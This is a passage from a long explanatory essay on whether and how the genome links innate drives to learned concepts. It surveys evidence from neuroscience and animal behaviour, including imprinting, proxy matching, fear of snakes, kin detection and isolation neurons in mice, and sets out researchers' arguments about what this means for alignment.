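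Brain regions that respond to particular categories are a harder problem for the hypothesis. In *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway of infants*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022) scanned babies between two and nine months old and found areas that preferred faces, scenes or bodies, in roughly the places where adults have them. Two months is early, but by then babies have already spent a lot of time looking at faces. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) removed this experience by raising three monkeys with human carers who wore masks. The monkeys developed areas for hands but not for faces.

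Those monkeys also showed no preference for looking at faces, whereas the face-deprived monkeys in the experiment Zador cites did prefer them. So few animals were tested that it is hard to tell which result is typical. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that the genome supplies a rough map of the visual field, and that the animal's looking habits then determine which categories form and where.

Developmental psychologists have made the most direct case for innate concepts. Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have several systems of *core knowledge*, each for one broad subject, such as objects, places, number or other agents. In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) played newborns sequences of, for example, 4 or 12 syllables and then showed them pictures with 4 or 12 objects. The babies looked longer when the numbers matched. At about two days old, they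 seem too young to have learned to match number across hearing and sight.

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Susan Carey accepts core knowledge but thinks people build most later concepts, including the exact whole numbers, by learning. She also holds that innate analysers of perceptual input pick out the things core knowledge is about. An innate idea of an agent would then depend on cues such as self-propelled motion, much like the face detector that Turner allows.

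The first premise therefore looks false if it means that babies start with no concepts at all. But Turner noted that the argument doesn't depend on learning from scratch. A baby could have an innate concept of an agent and still have to learn about death, cheating and grandfathers.

### Does a concept have a predictable place?

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever independently described the same puzzle in November 2025, in an interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He said evolution could easily make people want food that smells good, because smell is a chemical signal and the genome can specify connections from smell receptors to dopamine neurons. But no receptor detects good standing with other people, so the brain has to infer it from many pieces of information. Yet people reliably care about their standing, even those with serious mental and emotional problems, and Sutskever knew of no good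 hypothesis for how evolution produced this.

Sutskever and Turner see the same difficulty, but Sutskever feels sure that the social desires are "baked in" and wonders how, while Turner takes the difficulty as evidence that they are not. Sutskever is impressed by how reliably people develop these desires, but that doesn't show they are innate, since people everywhere also learn that water quenches thirst. He finds it especially puzzling that the desires evolved so recently, but they may be older than he thinks, because many other mammals live in groups and compete for rank.

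Sutskever guessed that evolution may have specified a location in the brain, like a set of GPS coordinates, and made activity there rewarding. He reasoned that neurons in the cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, so neurons that work on the same task have to be close together, and the resulting regions are in mostly the same places in everyone.

Patel objected that other senses take over the visual cortex in people born blind, and it would be surprising if these people didn't want others to like them. Turner had used blindness against the same idea in 2022, expecting a blind person's concept of a person to be in a very different place from a sighted person's. Sutskever agreed with Patel and offered what seemed an even stronger counterexample. Some children have half of their brain removed, and all their brain regions end up in the remaining half. Sutskever concluded that the locations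 aren't fixed, so the guess was wrong.

Both counterexamples are weaker than they sound. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) tested something close to Turner's prediction in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*. They scanned people listening to stories about what someone believed, and compared the results with scans from stories that didn't involve beliefs. Thinking about beliefs activated the same regions in people born blind as in sighted people. So blindness can change what the visual cortex does without moving the areas used for thinking about other minds.

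The missing-hemisphere case has a similar weakness. The two halves of the brain are roughly mirror images, so a location rule that applied to both sides would still work in the remaining half. *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) studied teenagers and young adults who had a stroke around birth that damaged the left side, where most people process language. Their language had moved to the right side, into areas that mirrored the usual ones. Regions do move after early damage, but apparently to predictable places.

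A more serious problem with a location rule is that a region is much coarser than a concept. A circuit that measured overall activity in one of the belief regions might detect that Nora is thinking about somebody's thoughts. It couldn't detect whether she is thinking about her grandfather or a character in a film, or whether that person admires or despises her. To distinguish these cases, the circuit would have to respond to the detailed pattern of activity within the region, and that pattern presumably depends on what each person has learned.

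A predictable location also doesn't show that a concept is innate. Reading is only a few thousand years old, too recent for a dedicated brain area to have evolved, yet literate people have an area for written words in much the same place. In *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, Saygin, Osher and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The area's connections to the rest of the brain at five predicted where it would be at eight.

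An experiment in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024), a paper Turner co-authored, changed his mind. The paper describes a way to choose where a concept will form in an artificial network by modifying how the network learns. Ordinarily, an error signal travels back through the whole network and adjusts every part that contributed to the error. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a chosen number on each path. Multiplying by 1 leaves the signal unchanged and multiplying by 0 blocks it, so each example can train one part of the network without changing another.

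In one test, the group trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the images. They used images of 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 to train only the last 16. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could rebuild the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

A second test is closer to Turner's problem. The group trained a language model of 303 million parameters, and whenever the next word was "California", they let the middle layers learn through only one of the many numbers those layers pass along. That number came to represent California, and increasing it made the model write about California. It also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the group had not routed there. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*, because a location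 that receives a few labelled examples also picks up related material that has no label. In a small game, the method worked when only 1 per cent of the training data had labels.

A brain could conceivably do something similar. Suppose an innate detector occasionally responded to faces and made one patch of cortex learn faster at those moments. Richer concepts about people might collect in that patch, and the genome could connect the patch to a reward. Turner raised the estimate to 30 per cent for this reason, but added that nobody knows whether the genome does this. The experiments involved only artificial networks, and the method still needs an initial label, which in a brain would have to come from a signal the genome can already use. Routing could therefore link rewards to richer concepts than an innate detector can recognise, but it would still need the detector.

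### Picking out a concept by examples

The AI researcher Leo Gao thinks that Turner's conclusion is wrong in principle, because a circuit can find a concept without having its location specified in advance. Suppose the genome encoded ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some mechanism could run the pictures through it and connect a reward to whichever neuron responded most strongly. Gao doesn't believe that the genome contains pictures, only that it could specify a few conditions that a concept has to meet and leave the brain's learning to supply the exact boundaries.

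This would take very little information. Ten black-and-white images of 32 by 32 dots would take 10 × 1,024 bits, or about 1.3 kilobytes. Picking one neuron out of the cortex's 10¹⁰ takes log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33 bits, so 33 conditions would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. Real concepts probably involve many neurons, and real conditions would overlap, but these estimates show why a vague description could be enough.

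Gao thinks the method could work even for death, by identifying it as what follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Turner replied that the concepts in this description are inaccessible too, so the genome would first need a way to find each of them. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, added that cultures have very different notions of death. Children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, whereas an innate aversion should appear as soon as they grasp the concept. Pope also thinks the fear of death needs no special explanation. He would hate to have his arm turn into a balloon animal, which evolution can't have prepared him for, because he can see that it would interfere with other things he cares about.

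Gao answered that cultures need only share the features that mattered to our ancestors. People who believe in ghosts still know that a dead lion can't kill them. But Gao conceded that the fear of death could come from other fears, and expected only a few things to be hard-coded. Turner accepted that some possible genome could use Gao's method but thought it unlikely that ours does. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how many learned concepts our genome refers to in this way.

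The search is the weakest part of Gao's proposal, because nobody has identified a mechanism that runs stored test cases through a finished cortex and rewires it according to the results. A more plausible version would leave out the stored pictures. The child sees real people, an innate detector fires for some of them, and the brain strengthens connections from whatever else is active then. This is ordinary learning from a proxy, here a simple detector that usually fires when the right thing is present. Turner and Pope both accept that the genome can influence people in this way.

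### A coarse world model that learning refines

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency, proposes that the genome supplies the important concepts, so it doesn't have to find them among learned ones. On this view, people are born with a coarse model of the world that includes concepts such as "other humans" and is just detailed enough to define what their rewards depend on. Everything they learn later refines this model, as a street map refines a map of the country.

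A little notation makes the idea clearer. Let *s* be a situation as the learned model describes it, and let *c*(*s*) be the same situation in the coarse innate model. The reward is then

R(s) = r(c(s))

where *r* is a rule that the genome can specify, since it refers only to innate categories. Suppose the coarse model contains "familiar person, close by". When Nora learns to recognise her grandfather, the detailed situation "Grandpa is in the kitchen" still maps onto that category, and the old reward applies to it. The genome never needs to locate "Grandpa". But the reward also can't distinguish him from any other familiar person, so her particular attachment to him has to come from learning.

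Turner asked what evidence supported this hypothesis in particular. Kosoy's reasons were mainly theoretical. Kosoy thought there should be a simple mathematical theory of agents that explains how they can have goals about more than their own sensations, and had found no better candidate. One reply from Turner and Pope's side was that many learning processes might arrive at such a theory's recommendations by themselves, because training rewards coherent behaviour. An organism could then behave as the theory describes without its genome specifying this.

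Core knowledge gives Kosoy's proposal better support than the mathematics does. If infants start with ideas of objects and agents and then build on them, something like the coarse model exists. The claim that later learning preserves the mapping *c* is harder to support. Carey thinks children sometimes do more than add detail and replace one set of concepts with another that they couldn't have expressed before. A reward attached to the old category would then need a new way to apply. There is little evidence so far about which core concepts, if any, feed directly into rewards.

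### Older systems that already have goals

Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, objects that Turner leaves out earlier evolution. Animals were regulating their bodies, finding food and avoiding danger long before the cortex evolved, and even organisms without neurons do much of this. The genome therefore already encoded circuits that specified many goals. When newer brain areas evolved, it only had to connect them to the older systems, mainly through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state.

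Hunger shows how this could work. Older circuits monitor the body's energy supply and define what counts as hungry. Newer areas receive signals from these circuits and learn to predict them, along with everything else. In the theory of predictive processing, which Kulveit favours, the genome fixes the expectation "not hungry", and the brain acts to make that expectation come true. It learns about kitchens, shops and stew because they help it do this. The important concepts are connected to the innate goals from the beginning because the brain formed them partly to predict those goals.

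Kulveit offers a test: imagine a dangerous-looking person with a weapon. The thought alone can produce bodily fear. This shows that a learned concept can set off an innate reaction, but not that the genome has access to the concept of an armed person. The thought of an unopened letter from the tax office can also produce bodily fear, and evolution can't have anticipated tax offices. The test is therefore equally consistent with a general ability to learn what leads to fear.

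Turner agreed that the original argument should have discussed these older systems, and that evolution might have attached simple circuits to our ancestors' simpler world models, but asked whether anyone knows that the genome gets access to abstract ideas this way. Turner also didn't see how bodily signals made love of family easier to explain. The genome can monitor a bodily variable for hunger, but loyalty to a brother has no obvious equivalent. His presence might be calming and his absence distressing, though, and those are bodily states.

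Kulveit's account probably best describes how innate goals and learned concepts connect. It also makes the dispute partly about wording. If the cortex learns to predict fear, and the prediction then triggers fear, Kulveit says the genome has "access" to the concept, while Turner would call this an indirect influence.

### Referring to a concept and influencing it

Kosoy asked Turner what "directly specified" meant, and Turner gave an example of what it excludes. Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and artificial networks develop similar edge detectors when they learn from images, though nobody programs them to. The genome could reliably give sighted people edge detectors in the same way, by building a suitable learner and relying on the edges people see. Turner calls this indirect specification.

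Kosoy still thought that "directly specified" had no clear meaning, and suggested a more exact question. If the adult brain is the output of a function, *b* = *f*(*g*, *e*), where *g* is the genome and *e* is the environment, we can ask how much some property of the brain, *h*(*b*), such as how much the person fears death, changes when the genome changes and how much it changes when the environment does. This measures influence, and genes could strongly influence the fear of death without any circuit that detects thoughts about death. But it doesn't identify the mechanism. Pope thinks the mechanism matters a great deal to alignment researchers, because they also have to influence a learner whose concepts they can't locate in advance.

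Turner's argument is close to decisive for concepts that belong to one person's life or one culture. Selection acts over many generations, so it can't have put information about Nora's grandfather or fair trials into her DNA. Gao's examples and Kosoy's coarse model don't change this, because both are limited to things that her ancestors regularly encountered.

The argument is much weaker for old, broad categories, such as a person being nearby or an animal moving. Infants may have some of these concepts before they learn much, the relevant brain regions are in fairly predictable places, and innate detectors could help determine what forms there. Turner's 30 per cent looks more reasonable here than the earlier 3 per cent. The trilemma allows a mixed answer, because the genome could refer directly to a few concepts but not to the vast majority.

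Both conclusions are compatible with genes having a strong and reliable effect on values. Nearly every child has caregivers, gets hurt and sees other people's faces, so a simple reward can lead to much the same value in almost everyone. But this reliability depends on the surroundings. A newly hatched bird that becomes attached to the first large moving thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it will follow a human if a human was there instead. If its genome referred to "mother" directly, it shouldn't follow the human.

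## How innate signals become attached to learned concepts

A chick hatches without knowing what its mother looks like, and within days it can tell her from other hens. Its genome can't specify her appearance, but it gives the chick a few simple preferences that draw it towards her while it learns. People may come to care about particular people, and to fear particular things, in much the same way. If so, the genome needs to specify only a crude detector and a learning process that builds on it.

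### Imprinting on a hen or a box

McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reviews decades of experiments on chicks and distinguishes two processes, one of which is an innate preference. Chicks that have never seen a hen will approach a stuffed jungle fowl, attracted by its head and neck, especially the face. The preference isn't specific to hens, since chicks also approach a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* reports that they also favour things that move by themselves and things that are red, the latter probably because adult chickens have red on their heads. The preference for the jungle fowl needs some experience, though not of hens. It doesn't appear in chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator, but a little handling brings it out.

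The other process is learning. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, brightly lit red box is enough to make a chick prefer that box for at least two days. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, a chick can tell it from another with similar plumage. This learning depends on a small region of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium, and chicks don't imprint if researchers remove that region beforehand. The innate preference seems to have a different basis, because a nerve poison that impairs imprinting leaves the preference intact.

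A hen looks different from the front and the side, so the chick also has to learn that these views belong to one animal. Early in imprinting, chicks prefer things slightly different from what they have just seen, which exposes them to more views. They also tend to group sights that alternate quickly. In one experiment, chicks that saw two views of a model hen in rapid alternation later took longer to learn to tell the views apart.

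Imprinting happens during a *sensitive period* in the first days after hatching. Thyroid hormone can extend this period, but not beyond about ten days. If the mother is absent, chicks will become attached to boxes, plastic cylinders or computer screens. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that attachment is stronger to objects that chicks spontaneously approach. The innate preference therefore makes chicks more likely to attach to their mother, but doesn't guarantee it.

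An early attachment can weaken. McCabe describes chicks that were trained with either a red box or a blue cylinder and exposed to the other object the next day. This exposure weakened their preference for the first object, but less so after an hour of initial training than after 15 minutes.

### Faces

The work on chicks led researchers to look for something similar in human newborns. The resulting theory also has two parts: *Conspec*, an innate tendency to look at faces, and *Conlern*, the learning about particular faces that follows. Newborns look more at face-like arrangements of dots than at the same dots upside down. But the innate detector may respond to something simpler than a face. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* describes how newborns also look longer at geometric patterns with more elements in the upper half. Faces fit this pattern because the eyes are above the mouth. A top-heavy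 pattern close to a baby is usually a face, so top-heaviness would be a useful proxy for one.

It is hard to prove that the human preference for faces is innate, since even newborns have usually seen some faces. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that one group reported that fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy respond to face-like patterns of light, but that other researchers have questioned the method. Chicks allow a cleaner test because researchers can hatch them in darkness. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes an experiment in which Rosa Salva and colleagues found that two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled versions of the same images. The two face-deprivation experiments in the previous section gave conflicting results on whether the monkeys preferred faces.

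### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, thinks that imprinting is one case of a general solution to Turner's problem, which he calls *proxy matching*:

1. The genome builds a simple proxy circuit that responds to something correlated with the target. For a chick this might be a large moving thing that stays nearby.
2. During a suitable period of development, the proxy is active at the same time as a learned representation of the target.
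3. The brain connects that learned representation to the innate reaction.
4. The learned representation gradually takes over, and the proxy matters less.

The proxy can be far cruder than the adult concept, because it only has to distinguish the target from whatever else is around at the time.

Proxy matching predicts specific mistakes. An animal should be easy to fool early, when only the proxy is working, and much harder to fool later. It should also learn the wrong target if it grows up where something other than the target triggers the proxy. Chicks that follow boxes fit this well. Cannell explains sexual attraction to pictures similarly, as a response to cues such as body shape and symmetry that used to come only from real people. That example is weaker evidence, because an adult who knows that a picture is a picture may still respond to it, so the learned concept has not replaced the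 proxy.

Cannell also asks whether a learner trained on a crude cat detector's labels can become better at recognising cats than the detector. It can if the detector's mistakes are random, because they average out, but it will learn any systematic mistakes. Suppose an innate spider detector fires on 80 per cent of the occasions when a spider is in view and on 5 per cent of other occasions, and its mistakes are random. A learner that already has the concept "spider" will come to predict that the detector fires with probability 0.8 when the concept is active and 0.05 when it isn't. Any threshold between these numbers separates spiders from everything else, even though the detector misses one spider in five. But if all the false alarms come from centipedes, the learner will find that centipedes also predict the detector's firing, and the person will recoil from both spiders and centipedes.

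### How one kind of motion can teach hands and gaze

A computer model shows this working with realistic images. Babies learn to recognise hands early, although hands are small, change shape constantly and don't stand out in a scene. In *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* (2012), Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed that babies have an innate sensitivity to *mover events*, in which something moving touches something still and makes it move or change. The moving thing is often a hand, but detecting the event requires only comparing image regions over time, with no concept of a hand or an object.

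*Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2018), a thesis on the same model, compared mover events with other simple cues. Each method selected patches from a ten-minute video of people walking around and handling objects, and the researchers counted how many of its best 2,500 showed hands.

| Cue | Patches that were hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events, with tracking | 64.7% |
| Points that change sharply in space and time | 38.1% |
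| Fastest motion | 16.8% |
| Fragments typical of images of people | 1.8% |
| Visually prominent regions | 0.5% |
| Regions that look like objects | 0.2% |

The comparison puts plain motion at a slight disadvantage, because half of its patches came from a second video in which people moved around without handling anything. But babies also see a lot of that kind of movement, and the mover rule picked out nothing in the second video.

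The model then learned what hands look like from the patches that the mover events had selected. At a strict setting, 97 per cent of the things it labelled as hands were hands, even though about a third of its training examples were not. It found only 2 per cent of the hands in view, mostly ones that were grasping objects. To find more, it followed each detected hand for up to two seconds and learned the new shapes it took. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and shoulders, so it could recognise an unfamiliar hand shape in a familiar posture. The new shape then helped it to recognise hands in unfamiliar postures.

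The model used the same cue to learn where people are looking. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so at each mover event the model stored an image of the person's face together with the direction from the face to the point of contact. After training, it could estimate the gaze of people it had never seen almost as accurately as adults judging the same kind of images. The model needed a ready-made face detector for this, so a newborn's interest in faces may have to come before learning to follow gaze.

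The experiment shows that an innate cue can produce a concept much more accurate than the cue, though it doesn't establish that babies learn this way. The training videos came from a fixed camera and showed only a few people. The first labels came from the senses, whereas the gradient routing experiments in the previous section needed someone to supply them.

### The short-term predictor

A person who fears spiders has to do more than recognise them, because the concept also has to set off the fear. In *The short-term predictor*, Byrnes describes a type of circuit that could make this connection. It has three kinds of signal:

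- The *context* is any information that might be useful, including sights, words, places and learned concepts.
- The *supervisor* is the signal the circuit learns to anticipate, such as the innate command to flinch.
- The *output* is the circuit's prediction of the supervisor, usually a fraction of a second ahead.

In Byrnes's example, a golfer often hears someone yell "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits him in the face, and he soon flinches at the shout. The genome could also build in a reflex to flinch at anything that rapidly gets bigger in the visual field, which would work from birth. But a fixed reflex couldn't use the knowledge "I am playing golf". The predictor can, because it receives many context signals and strengthens whichever ones tend to come before the supervisory signal, without anyone having to specify beforehand what they mean.

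A standard learning rule makes the idea exact. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if a context feature is active and 0 if it isn't, and let *wᵢ* be the strength of its connection to the output. The prediction *y* and the update are

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(t − y)xᵢ

where *t* is the supervisor's signal and α is again the learning rate. The error, t − y, tells the circuit how far its output was from the correct one and in which direction. A reward gives less information, because it indicates only how well things went and leaves the learner to find a better action by trial and error.

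Suppose a child sees a spider three times and an innate detector responds fully each time, so t = 1. Two features are active, a moving shape and the concept "spider". Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.25.

| Sighting | Prediction | Error | Each weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

If someone now says there is a spider behind her, the word activates the concept, but she sees no moving shape, so the innate detector does not fire. The prediction is still 0.4375, a little under half the full reaction. Byrnes thinks this prediction can trigger the reaction by itself, which would explain why people get nervous when they only hear about a spider.

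So far the two features have equal weights because they have always appeared together. Then a dry leaf blows across the floor. It is a moving shape, but the detector does not respond, so t = 0 and the weight for moving shapes falls to about 0.33. After enough spiders and leaves, that weight approaches 0 and the weight for "spider" approaches 1. The prediction then depends almost entirely on the learned concept rather than the rough visual feature, as proxy matching requires.

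These predictions cover only a moment, but Byrnes argues in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* that adding a feedback loop to the same circuit could produce longer-term ones, such as that a meal is likely within ten minutes. On this view, the temporal difference learning that brought Nora to the kitchen uses the same basic circuit.

### Keeping irrelevant thoughts out

The rule raises the weight of every active feature, including irrelevant ones. Suppose the child is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the first spider appears. The daydream is then a third active feature, and its weight also rises to 0.25. If the child doesn't have this daydream during later sightings, its weight stays at 0.25, and thinking about Taylor Swift will produce a quarter-strength spider reaction.

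Byrnes's solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is *involuntary attention*. When the innate detector fires, it turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces the cortex to attend to what the eyes are seeing. The daydream stops before the predictor updates, so the daydream's feature is 0 and its weight doesn't change. The features that remain are useful, such as the spider's legs, its web and that corner of the basement.

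The second part of the proposal is that the learning rate changes. The detector does not fire when the child only imagines a spider, so if the predictor kept learning at the same rate, each thought of a spider would cut that weight by a quarter, from 0.4375 to 0.33 and then 0.25. Byrnes suggests that the learning rate falls to zero, or nearly zero, unless the person is attending to what is in view. This would let the predictor respond to imagined spiders without learning from them.

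This can't be true of all fear learning. Reddan, Wager and Schiller reported in 2018 that people who had learned to expect a shock after certain sounds lost much of this response just by imagining the sounds. Imagining worked about as well as hearing the sounds again without a shock. The learning rate may be lower during idle thought than during deliberate practice, but it evidently isn't always zero.

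Some parts of this account are much better established than others. Neuroscientists widely agree that the cerebellum learns from error signals of this kind, and strong evidence suggests that the amygdala is involved in learning what to fear. Animals clearly have innate visual reactions that depend on the brainstem. The human amygdala and striatum may also contain many separate predictors, each with its own supervisor in the hypothalamus or brainstem, but this is a hypothesis. Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid" but is less certain about the attention and learning-rate mechanisms. The chemical messenger acetylcholine may be involved in both, but he doesn't know the details. No one has traced the whole route in a human brain from a spider detector to the learned concept and back to the fear.

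### Snakes, flowers and frightened monkeys

The predictor as described would learn to fear flowers as easily as snakes if the supervisor fired equally often for both. Monkeys don't seem to learn this way. Rhesus monkeys from the wild are often terrified of snakes. Many laboratory-reared monkeys aren't, but they soon become afraid if they watch a wild one panic at a snake.

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether a monkey's learning to fear an object by watching another monkey depends on what the object is. They edited videotapes so that the same footage of a frightened monkey seemed to show it reacting to either toy snakes or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version or the other over 12 sessions. Before and after, the experimenters put the object in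 a clear box and checked whether each monkey would reach over it for food. The monkeys that saw the snake tapes became afraid of toy snakes, but those that saw the flower tapes didn't become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

The bias seems to be specific to pairing snakes with fear, rather than a result of monkeys paying less attention to flowers. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, monkeys learned about equally fast whether filmed snakes or filmed flowers signalled a food reward. In the learning rule, α is high when a snake-like shape coincides with fear and low when a flower does, but about the same for both when the outcome is food. The innate part is a readiness to learn to fear snakes from another monkey's fear.

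Human babies show something similar but weaker. DeLoache and LoBue (2009) found that 9- and 10-month-old babies reacted no differently to films of snakes than to films of other animals. But babies between 7 and 18 months looked longer at the snakes when they heard a frightened voice than a happy one. The effect disappeared with still photographs, so movement seems to be part of the cue.

Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, did get a response to still pictures. Six-month-olds' pupils widened more for spiders than for flowers, and more for snakes than for fish, which suggests greater arousal. In a commentary on the paper, Denzer (2018) disputes the conclusion that babies have evolved to be ready for these dangers. Denzer objects that the paper gives no zoological or fossil evidence that spiders and snakes threatened early humans, and questions the link between wide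 pupils and fear. The second objection is more serious here, because a baby who is merely interested in a spider could show the same response.

In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Öhman and Mineka (2001) propose that primates have an evolved fear module, centred on the amygdala, that responds automatically to ancient dangers and can barely be influenced by conscious thought. A simpler possibility is that the visual system draws attention to snake-like shapes, which gives people more opportunities to learn to fear them. But the monkeys learned equally well about food, which suggests that attention isn't the whole explanation, at least for them. The bias may be quite weak in humans. When mothers reacted with alarm to toys in a study by Dubi and colleagues (2008), toddlers became wary of toy mushrooms and flowers as well as toy snakes and spiders.

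### Recognising brothers and sisters

Nobody can see genetic relatedness, so a genome that favours helping siblings and avoiding incest with them has to rely on proxies. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live together as young children rarely find each other attractive as adults. McCabe reports that Japanese quail similarly prefer their first cousins to the birds they grew up with.

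The *Westermarck effect* should also occur between unrelated children raised together, and there is evidence that it does. Some families in Taiwan used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met as adults. Researchers also noticed that children who grew up together in the communal houses of Israeli kibbutzim very rarely married each other. The kibbutz evidence is weaker than it once seemed. When Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people raised this way, they found little sexual aversion, and many of them recalled being attracted to some of their peers.

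In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides tried to identify the proxies. An older child can see her mother care for a newborn, which is a very good cue that the baby is her sibling. A younger child can't have seen this with an older sibling, so he has to rely on something else, such as how many years they lived together. The researchers asked people about their childhoods, how much they helped each sibling, how disgusting they would find sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought sibling incest was in general.

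The answers followed the predicted pattern. Younger siblings who had lived with their sibling for more years reported giving more help and feeling stronger sexual disgust. Among older siblings who had seen their mother with the baby, the number of years together made little difference. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of relatedness, the *kinship index*, which influences both generosity and sexual aversion. Sznycer and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern for generosity in six studies across California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina.

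These studies rely on self-reports, and researchers can't randomly assign children to siblings. Parents also teach children how to treat their siblings, but that doesn't easily explain why years together should affect the younger child so much more than the older one. This difference is also a problem for Cannell's proposal that the brain estimates kinship from how much of the cortex it devotes to modelling a person. That would measure familiarity, and familiarity alone should affect older and younger siblings in the same way.

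The mother-and-baby cue is partly learned, since the child first has to learn which woman is her mother. One attachment can therefore supply the cue for another, so a fault in the first should cause a fault in the second.

### Does the genome ever find the concept?

Turner doesn't accept imprinting as a counterexample to the inaccessibility argument, because a chick's innate preferences respond to sensory signals. Turner also can't think of a proxy that would reliably pick out something like "this person is cheating me". Cannell replies that a proxy locates the concept well enough as long as childhood is reasonably normal.

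Turner is right that the genome doesn't specify where the concept "spider" is in the brain. In Byrnes's account, it specifies where the predictor's output goes, and learning connects the concept to that output. An adult would then have a signal, in a place the genome specifies, that becomes active when she thinks about spiders. This is very close to what the inaccessibility argument seemed to rule out. Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, works the same way. A predictor learns what the mother looks like, its updates stop when the sensitive period ends, and an innate circuit can then use the predictor's output to reward staying close to her.

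Misdirected imprinting suggests that a bird's genome specifies a proxy for "mother" rather than the concept itself, and the evidence on snakes and siblings supports a similar conclusion. Such a proxy can still be good enough. Animals mostly grew up with their mothers and siblings, so mistakes were rare and selection against them was weak.

The innate signal still has to correlate reliably with the learned concept. Nora's grandfather had a face and a voice, and he was there when she was warm and well fed, so innate signals had many chances to become attached to him. Cheating, however, has no particular look or sound. The victim's anger might serve as a signal, but people get angry about many other things, and something would first have to make them angry about being cheated. Cannell suggests that complicated cases involve several steps. In jealousy, attraction would first fix attention on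 one person, and then cues such as that person's smiles and glances at somebody else would supply the next signal. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it the way Cook and Mineka tested the fear of snakes.

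## Where human social drives come from

Innate detectors can respond to snakes and spiders, but other people's feelings and opinions are harder to detect. Suppose Nora's sister tells her that their aunt thought the anniversary dinner was beautiful. Nora is pleased, and she would have been just as pleased to read it in a letter. Her pleasure depends on what she believes her aunt thinks, which no sense organ detects.

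Some researchers think the genome provides a circuit for human social drives. Others think that caring about people's feelings is a side effect of how brains model other people, or that people learn to want approval because it brings them other things. The most direct evidence concerns a simpler drive, the wish for company, and much of it comes from mice.

### Neurons that track company

Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard suspected that the need for company works like hunger. Hunger neurons are active while an animal lacks food, not while it eats, so the group looked for neurons active while a mouse is alone. They isolated mice for several days, reunited them, and recorded which cells in the hypothalamus were active in each phase, according to Harvard Gazette's *Food, water — and a friendly face* (2025).

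They found two groups of cells in a small area called the medial preoptic nucleus. *Isolation neurons* become active soon after a mouse loses its companions and fall silent when it rejoins them. *Reunion neurons* do the opposite, and they also inhibit the isolation neurons. The group used light to control both types of cell. The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* reports that activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had plenty of company spend more time with others. Mice normally socialise more after isolation, but silencing the isolation neurons reduced this increase, and so did activating the reunion neurons.

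Mice also came to prefer a chamber where the researchers had activated their reunion neurons. Activity in these cells therefore trains behaviour, which researchers couldn't learn from counting cell types.

Touch seems to satisfy the need. Mice that could see, hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still behaved afterwards as if they had been alone. But a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced how much they caught up on social contact, and most of the isolation neurons stopped firing while a mouse was inside it. Soft pressure on the skin is therefore a proxy for company, and cloth can fool a mouse much as a red box fools a chick. The genome can specify this drive without encoding a concept of a companion.

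The comparison with hunger has limits, because mice begin to avoid company after more than four weeks alone, whereas starving animals don't begin to avoid food in this way. The group studied only females, because males also want to mate and fight. Some strains of mice are very sensitive to isolation and others hardly respond to it. Nobody knows yet whether people have the same circuit.

Dopamine neurons in the brainstem are also involved. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* (2016) reports that the incoming connections to these neurons changed after mice were briefly isolated. The neurons responded more strongly when an isolated mouse first met another mouse, and activating them made mice more interested in company.

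### A day without people

Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, looked for something comparable in humans. Forty healthy, sociable adults each spent ten hours without people, email, social media or fiction and, on another day, ten hours without food. After each day, they lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite social activities, their favourite foods and, for comparison, flowers.

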